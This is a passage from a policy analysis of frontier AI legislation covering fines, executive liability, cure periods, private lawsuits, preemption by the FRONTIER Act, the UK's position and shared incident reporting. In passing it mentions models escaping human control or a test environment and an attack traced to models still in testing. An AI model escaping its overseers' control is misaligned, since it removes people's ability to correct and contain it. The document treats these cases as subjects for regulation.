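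A very small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 2000) reported that when day-care centres in Israel began fining parents a small amount for collecting children late, about twice as many came late. Parents seem to have treated the fine as a fee for extra care. A company's lawyers could see a $1 million penalty the same way.

SB 53's defenders can reply that a lawsuit hurts a developer more than the penalty does, because it exposes internal messages, worries investors and may put off government customers. If A were worth $200 billion and a lawsuit reduced its share price by 1 per cent, its owners would lose $2 billion. The threat of a lawsuit deters breaches the public would find shocking, but only weakly deters technical ones such as a skipped test.

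To make the fine fit the offence, a drafter can set the maximum at a share of the developer's turnover or a multiple of its gain from the violation, whichever is higher. If the chance of having to pay is one in five, the fine has to exceed five times the gain to deter a violation. Because no fine could cover the damage from a pandemic, the aim is to make precautions worth taking before anyone is hurt.

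### Personal liability

The main argument for penalising individuals is that a fine on a company falls on its shareholders, while the executive who rushed the launch may already have received a bonus. The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to wilfully breach an emergency order. The San Francisco Focal reports that one of the bills introduced in California in December would go much further and impose criminal liability on developers whose models escape human control.

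Punishing developers for a model's escape regardless of fault would be a mistake. Even careful companies may lose control of a model, and their staff would have a strong reason to conceal it. Executives might also avoid asking for test results that could later incriminate them.

American financial law takes a narrower approach. Since 2002, the chief executives of listed companies have had to certify their companies' accounts, and one who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison. A frontier AI law could require a similar signature on each model report and criminalise only knowingly signing a false one. The person who signs should be the executive with the power to stop the release. If the head of safety signs alone, that job carries the greatest personal risk, which could deter good applicants from the role that most needs them.

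### Time to correct a breach

A cure period lets a company avoid a penalty by correcting a breach within a set time after the regulator points it out. It spares honest companies a fine for a late form, and it often gets the problem fixed sooner than a lawsuit would. But if the cure period is automatic, a company can ignore the law until the regulator's notice arrives and then comply without penalty. The fine for a first breach is then zero, so even certain detection would not deter it.

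California's privacy law originally gave businesses 30 days to fix a violation. When voters created the state's privacy agency, they also removed that guarantee and let officials decide whether to allow a business time to fix the problem.

Whether a developer gets time to correct a violation should depend on whether correction undoes the damage. The public loses little if a developer publishes its framework ten days late. But if it releases a model without a promised safeguard, adding the safeguard later does not undo any harmful help the model has already given. A statute could allow 30 days to correct a late or incomplete document, once for each duty, and no time for false statements, unreported incidents or releases without required safeguards.

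### Private lawsuits

The RAISE Act bars private lawsuits over violations of its duties, and under SB 53 only the Attorney General can recover the penalties. These limits leave enforcement to officials who may lack staff or be reluctant to offend a powerful employer. Private plaintiffs bring their own money and lawyers and do not need the governor's approval.

Illinois shows how effective and how excessive private lawsuits can be. Its 2008 biometric privacy law lets individuals claim $1,000 or more when a company collects data such as fingerprints without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that every scan counted as a separate violation, which exposed the restaurant chain White Castle to damages it estimated at $17 billion for fewer than 10,000 employees. The following year, the legislature limited each person to one recovery.

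A missing test in a safety framework also has no obvious victim until something goes wrong. Paying damages to millions of users who suffered no loss would enrich lawyers without making models safer. American water pollution law has a better design. Citizens can sue a polluter, but they must first give the polluter and the government 60 days' notice, and they cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the case in court. If they win, the court can order the polluter to comply, and any penalty goes to the Treasury. A frontier AI law could copy these rules and allow suits only for clear breaches, such as failing to publish a required document.

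Ordinary negligence law lets people injured by a model sue to recover their losses, and a drafter should state that a bar on private enforcement does not take that right away. Gluck notes that the RAISE Act lets a developer argue that someone else, such as a customer who misused the model, was responsible for the harm. That seems fair as long as the court also considers whether the developer should have foreseen the misuse.

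### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from penalties or lawsuits if it has met a stated condition. According to Gluck, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains one. Under an early version of California's SB 813, developers certified by an approved private body would have had a defence against personal injury claims. Supporters argue that certainty encourages companies to accept outside checks and invest in recognised safeguards. But if a certificate brings immunity, developers will pay well for one that is easy to get, and injured people may have nobody to sue when the certifier was wrong.

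Certification, like meeting minimum safety requirements, could instead count in the developer's favour without giving it immunity. A court would treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care, but a plaintiff or the state could rebut it.

The case for leniency is stronger when a developer reports its own breach. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives most or all of the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation, disclose it within 21 days and correct it. The right discount for AI developers depends on how likely they are to be caught. Suppose A discovers that it has committed a breach carrying a $600 million fine, which it has a 30 per cent chance of paying if it keeps quiet. It would then pay $180 million on average. With a 50 per cent discount for reporting, A would pay $300 million, so it would do better to keep quiet. With a 75 per cent discount, it would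 pay $150 million and should report. That is still more than the $100 million it could gain from an early release, so the discount would not make the original breach worthwhile.

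## Fitting the law to state, national and foreign rules

A developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. Drafters in each place need to know how far their law applies outside their jurisdiction and whether another legislature can override it.

### Binding a developer based elsewhere

A jurisdiction can impose duties on a company only if it has some link to that company. Suppose company A has its headquarters in Texas and trains its models there. Each of the following links could still bring it under another jurisdiction's law.

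| Link | Example | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the model to the market | EU AI Act | A developer that keeps the model to itself or sells it only elsewhere |
| Offices, staff or research sites | California's proposed ballot initiative | A developer that moves out |
| Operation or use of the model there | RAISE Act | A developer that blocks local users |
| Harmful effects there | Proposal for a British law | Few in theory, but a company with no local assets can ignore the order |

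The EU's rules apply to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. California's SB 53 does not specify any connection to the state that a developer must have. An American state can normally sue an outside company only if the company has deliberately done business there and the case relates to that business, but a developer that sells subscriptions to Californians would easily meet that test.

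The FRONTIER Act covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". Its sponsors chose those words because the Constitution gives Congress power over such commerce.

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test based on effects, under which foreign developers would have to obey the British act if the harm their models might do in Britain was both "substantial and foreseeable". The government would normally rely on assurances from trustworthy foreign regulators and act directly only in an emergency. This test could cover a model that a foreign company uses only inside its own laboratory, which a law based on sales would miss. Models can do harm before they are sold, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

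A law that covers foreign developers has little effect if the regulator cannot enforce its decisions against them. Courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's model weights and run them.

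A developer like B could be just as hard to reach if it were based abroad, had no staff or customers outside its home country, and published its weights. A regulator could still ask cloud companies within its borders to stop hosting the model, or bar public bodies from buying services built on it. The largest developers are easier to reach because they would lose too much revenue by leaving Europe or California.

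### How Congress could displace state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. Even if a federal statute doesn't mention state law, courts will set aside a state rule that makes it impossible to obey the federal one or that obstructs Congress's purpose.

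The broadest recent attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that Republicans put into a budget bill in 2025. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower version in June 2026 in their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal duties close to SB 53's and required large frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers. It also covered subjects far from catastrophic risk, such as advance notice of mass layoffs caused by AI. In return, it would have barred states for three years from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how companies offered and used AI, and their general laws would have continued to apply.

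Many state rules cover both development and use. Suppose a state required chatbots to refuse requests for help with self-harm. A company could comply by adding a filter to its app, which is part of offering the product, or by retraining the model, which is development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects such cases to cause uncertainty, but the draft would clearly have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

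Trahan's office said those three laws would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft itself did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. The draft would also have displaced California's AB 2013, which covers training data, and part of a state law on watermarking. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the current minimum requirements into a federal maximum. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

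### The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause

The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced seven weeks later, limits preemption to three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still pass general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

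The clause is narrower than the draft's but has no end date, and its wording is ambiguous. It bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new, because they existed before the federal act. The sponsors plainly intend the clause to cover SB 53, since Representative Lori Trahan's office names it as a target, along with the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Replacing "new" with "additional to this act", or listing the state laws that stay in force, would settle whether the clause covers existing laws.

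A literal reading also produces an odd result, because the three subjects do not include limits on research or orders to stop a model. The clause could displace a state's duty to publish a safety framework but leave in place the ceiling on research in SB 27 and the power to suspend a model in AB 1. A court might still strike down those provisions for obstructing the federal act's own procedure for emergency orders, but Congress should decide whether to displace them.

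Smaller developers could be left with no duty to report incidents. The federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the incident-reporting part of the preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives text refers to incidents involving "an AI model", with no minimum size. If B's model, trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, escaped its test environment, B would have no federal duty to report it, and California might be unable to require a report.

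Another gap could open in the first year after enactment. Large developers would have that year to publish their first federal frameworks, but the clause contains no matching delay. If it displaced SB 53 immediately, A might have no enforceable framework during that time.

The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws when the federal replacement might not survive review. If a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption clause standing, neither level of government could enforce any. A better clause might read:

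> A state may not enforce a disclosure, auditing or incident reporting duty against a developer while that developer is subject to an equivalent duty under this act. This section does not apply before the federal duty takes effect or while a court order prevents enforcement of that federal duty.

Other proposals would make federal law a floor. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked Congress for binding federal standards that would leave states free to go further. In November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a plan that would keep stronger state laws in force. The plan is only an outline, so it is not yet clear how it would define "stronger".

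| Proposal | State rules displaced | Duration | Effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most limits on AI | Ten years, later five | Would have blocked it |
| Great American AI Act draft | Rules specifically on model development | Three years | Displaced |
| FRONTIER Act | New duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | Probably displaced |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline | Stronger state laws stay | Not applicable | Stays where it is stronger |

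### The 2025 executive order and the 2026 elections

President Trump also tried to stop state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Department of Commerce to list the laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the list. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

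An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and this one didn't stop states from passing more. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, but that case concerned an algorithmic discrimination law, which regulates how companies use AI to make decisions about people.

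The November elections made broad preemption less likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, upending Republican plans to preempt state AI laws, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, and judged strong AI legislation much more likely.

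Even with such large majorities, Democrats could not legislate alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president also keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, which on the early figures would require 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

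Trump wants a single national rule, so he may sign a federal bill only if it preempts some state law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard could follow. A state drafter should therefore write a law that can work for years without a federal one, and include a severability clause so that the rest stays in force if Congress or a court removes a part.

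### One national rule or several state ones

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", as one of them, Scott Peters, calls it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). So far AEI counts only three state laws, which share the same core duties and have similar thresholds. If A spent $20 million a year complying with the first law and $1 million a year on each similar law after that, ten laws would cost it $29 million a year, or about 0.15 per cent of its revenue.

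Conflicting laws are a more serious problem. If one state required A to publish a description of a security flaw within 30 days and another forbade publication until A had fixed it, A might be unable to obey both. States could also require different tests for the same danger, which would make A's specialists repeat work without learning anything.

A better argument for a national rule is that the federal government has information that states lack, including much of the classified material needed to test whether a model can help someone build nuclear weapons. A pathogen made in Ohio with a model's help would also spread to other states, and voters in Ohio have no say over California's regulator.

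The argument for letting states act first is that Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, while three states have. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state may serve as a laboratory for the rest of the country. State experiments can show which clauses work, although catastrophes are too rare to show which law prevents them. For example, the attack on Hugging Face showed that SB 53 defines an incident too narrowly, and later drafters can avoid that mistake. If Congress had put the same definition in a national law, correcting it would have taken another act of Congress.

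State enforcement is also a safeguard in case the federal regulator is too friendly to the industry. California's SB 53, however, prevents cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Car pollution law offers a compromise. Congress generally forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars, but lets California do so with a federal waiver, and other states may copy California's rules. Manufacturers therefore face at most two standards. The weakness is that the federal government can withdraw waivers, as Congress and the president did with several in 2025. For frontier AI, Congress could let states choose between the federal rules and one stricter set, and require good reasons for withdrawing that option.

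### Interstate commerce

Even without a federal AI law, a state cannot discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefit justifies. Opponents of state AI laws rely mainly on the second limit, because the frontier laws treat companies from every state alike.

The leading case is a 2023 Supreme Court decision on California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small crates. Nearly all the farms affected were in other states, but the Court rejected the farmers' challenge and held that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes what people do elsewhere.

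That ruling helps SB 53, but an opponent could exploit a difference between farming and AI development. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Texas, but A cannot sensibly spend $420 million on training a second model for Californians. One state's rule about training therefore becomes a rule for the whole country. The burden is still slight if the law only requires A to publish documents, and the benefit to Californians is easy to explain.

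SB 27 would be harder to defend. Its ceiling would restrict A's research in Texas even if the resulting model never reached a customer in California. In 2015 the federal appeals court for California struck down part of a state law requiring royalties on art sales, because that part applied to sales made entirely outside the state. It is unclear how much of that reasoning survives the pork case, but SB 27's opponents would use it.

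A drafter can reduce the risk by limiting duties to developers that offer or use their models in the state, as New York does. But a law that covered only models on sale in California would miss dangerous internal use in Texas. One solution is to require any developer that sells in California to assess and report on all its frontier models, but to let the regulator stop activity involving a model only if that activity occurs in the state or is likely to have effects there.

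### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak. Courts usually allow a state to make a company disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its product if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

Two 2024 rulings by the same federal appeals court show how a frontier AI law could fail under the First Amendment. The court found that a California statute probably compelled opinions on controversial subjects by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. It found that a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful content was probably unconstitutional too.

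The second ruling is the closer precedent, because SB 53 also requires companies to assess risks and publish summaries. The state can respond that whether a model helps people make a pathogen is a factual question about a product, even if the answer is uncertain, while whether a video harms a child depends partly on one's values. A developer could reply that catastrophic risk from AI is publicly controversial, and that the law makes developers describe their own products as dangerous.

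The most relevant ruling on an AI disclosure law favours the state. xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, arguing that the duty to publish summaries of training data compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The ruling may offer less support for a frontier safety law, because it was preliminary and a list of data sources is more plainly factual than a risk assessment.

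A cautious drafter would require a company to disclose test results, thresholds and the safeguards applied, but not how dangerous it believes its model to be. Confidential reports to a regulator are also easier to defend than public statements. If a court struck down the duty to publish, a separate duty to file the same information confidentially might survive.

### The United Kingdom: testing without a frontier law

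The United Kingdom has one of the best public testing bodies in the world, but no law requires developers to cooperate with it. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. In that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, the government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. No bill followed, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one. Around September 2026, the House of Lords rejected amendments on the subject.

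UK ministers have argued that existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it, and that a hasty law could deter investment. British newspapers reported in 2025 that the government also wanted to align with the Trump administration.

The argument about existing regulators is sound for a bank's loan software or a hospital's diagnostic tool, but weak for a frontier model, because neither financial nor medical regulators are responsible for checking before release whether a chatbot can help make a weapon. A better reason for waiting is that Britain benefits from foreign laws. When A publishes a safety framework to comply with California law, people in London can read it too, and a safeguard that A adds to meet EU rules will often also protect British users.

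Britain does not automatically receive the confidential part, such as A's incident reports to New York or its answers to the European AI Office. It also cannot order a correction. If the AI Security Institute found that A's biology filter was missing, it could only tell A.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, proposed a dedicated regulator in July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the regulator could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm. Officials could then act on the findings of the UK's testing institute, but developers might become warier of the testers. Keeping the testing institute separate from the regulator would preserve some of the developers' trust, as long as the institute had to pass on evidence of serious danger.

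Caputo and colleagues would likewise turn the institute into an arm's-length body and leave open who should regulate. They also suggest offering free evaluations to developers of open-weight models, which would give hard-to-reach companies a reason to take part.

A British law would have more force than the country's share of AI sales suggests. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so British courts could reach their staff and assets. The government could begin with a short act requiring developers to send the institute whatever they already file in California or the EU and to report incidents that affect Britain. This would cost the companies little and require no new test or threshold.

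### Avoiding duplicate filings

A common template is the easiest way to save work. In 2000 drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a shared format for applications to sell a medicine. Four of its five parts are the same everywhere, and the first holds each region's own forms. A model report could likewise have a common core on tests, results and safeguards, plus a short annex for local matters such as New York's ownership statement.

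A could already do much of this by itself. The EU's Code calls for more detail than SB 53 does, so A could write its full report for the AI Office and publish a redacted version in California. The main obstacle is differing definitions. If a modification is substantial under one law but not another, A would have to report on two schedules, even with a single template.

Recognition goes a step further by letting a filing in one place satisfy a duty in another. SB 53 has a clause of this kind for incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then complies with the state's, and breaks California's law if it breaks the federal one. That last condition preserves the state's power to sue. The clause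 covers only incidents and only federal rules, but a drafter could extend it:

> A developer may satisfy a filing duty under this act with a document prepared for another jurisdiction if the document contains everything this act requires and reaches the regulator by this act's deadline. A false statement in the document is a breach of this act.

Accepting another regulator's judgement is riskier than accepting the same paperwork. Most aviation authorities relied heavily on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the two crashes, the European regulator did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. A state could accept an Illinois audit report as evidence of what A did, but still decide for itself whether A's safeguards were adequate.

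Audits are a promising area for cooperation because qualified auditors are scarce. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States already accept a single audit of a medical device maker's quality controls. For frontier AI, regulators could agree on how independent the auditor must be and which tests to repeat, and each could add its own questions.

A shared reporting system could spare developers from reporting the same incident several times. Suppose the hospital break-in that A traced to its model on Tuesday 2 March is reportable under every law. A's report would be due on Friday morning in New York and Illinois, on Sunday under the EU's Code and on 17 March in California. One notice sent through a shared portal on Friday morning would meet all four deadlines. A could list on the form the laws it thinks apply, without that counting as an admission.

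Governments need legal authority to share the reports with each other. SB 53 lets California pass them to federal agencies and other state agencies, but does not list foreign regulators. A drafter could add foreign regulators that promise the same confidentiality. The receiving government should also respect any protection that the sending government gave for reporting a near miss. Otherwise A's lawyers would write every report with the strictest prosecutor who might receive it in mind, and all the regulators would learn less.
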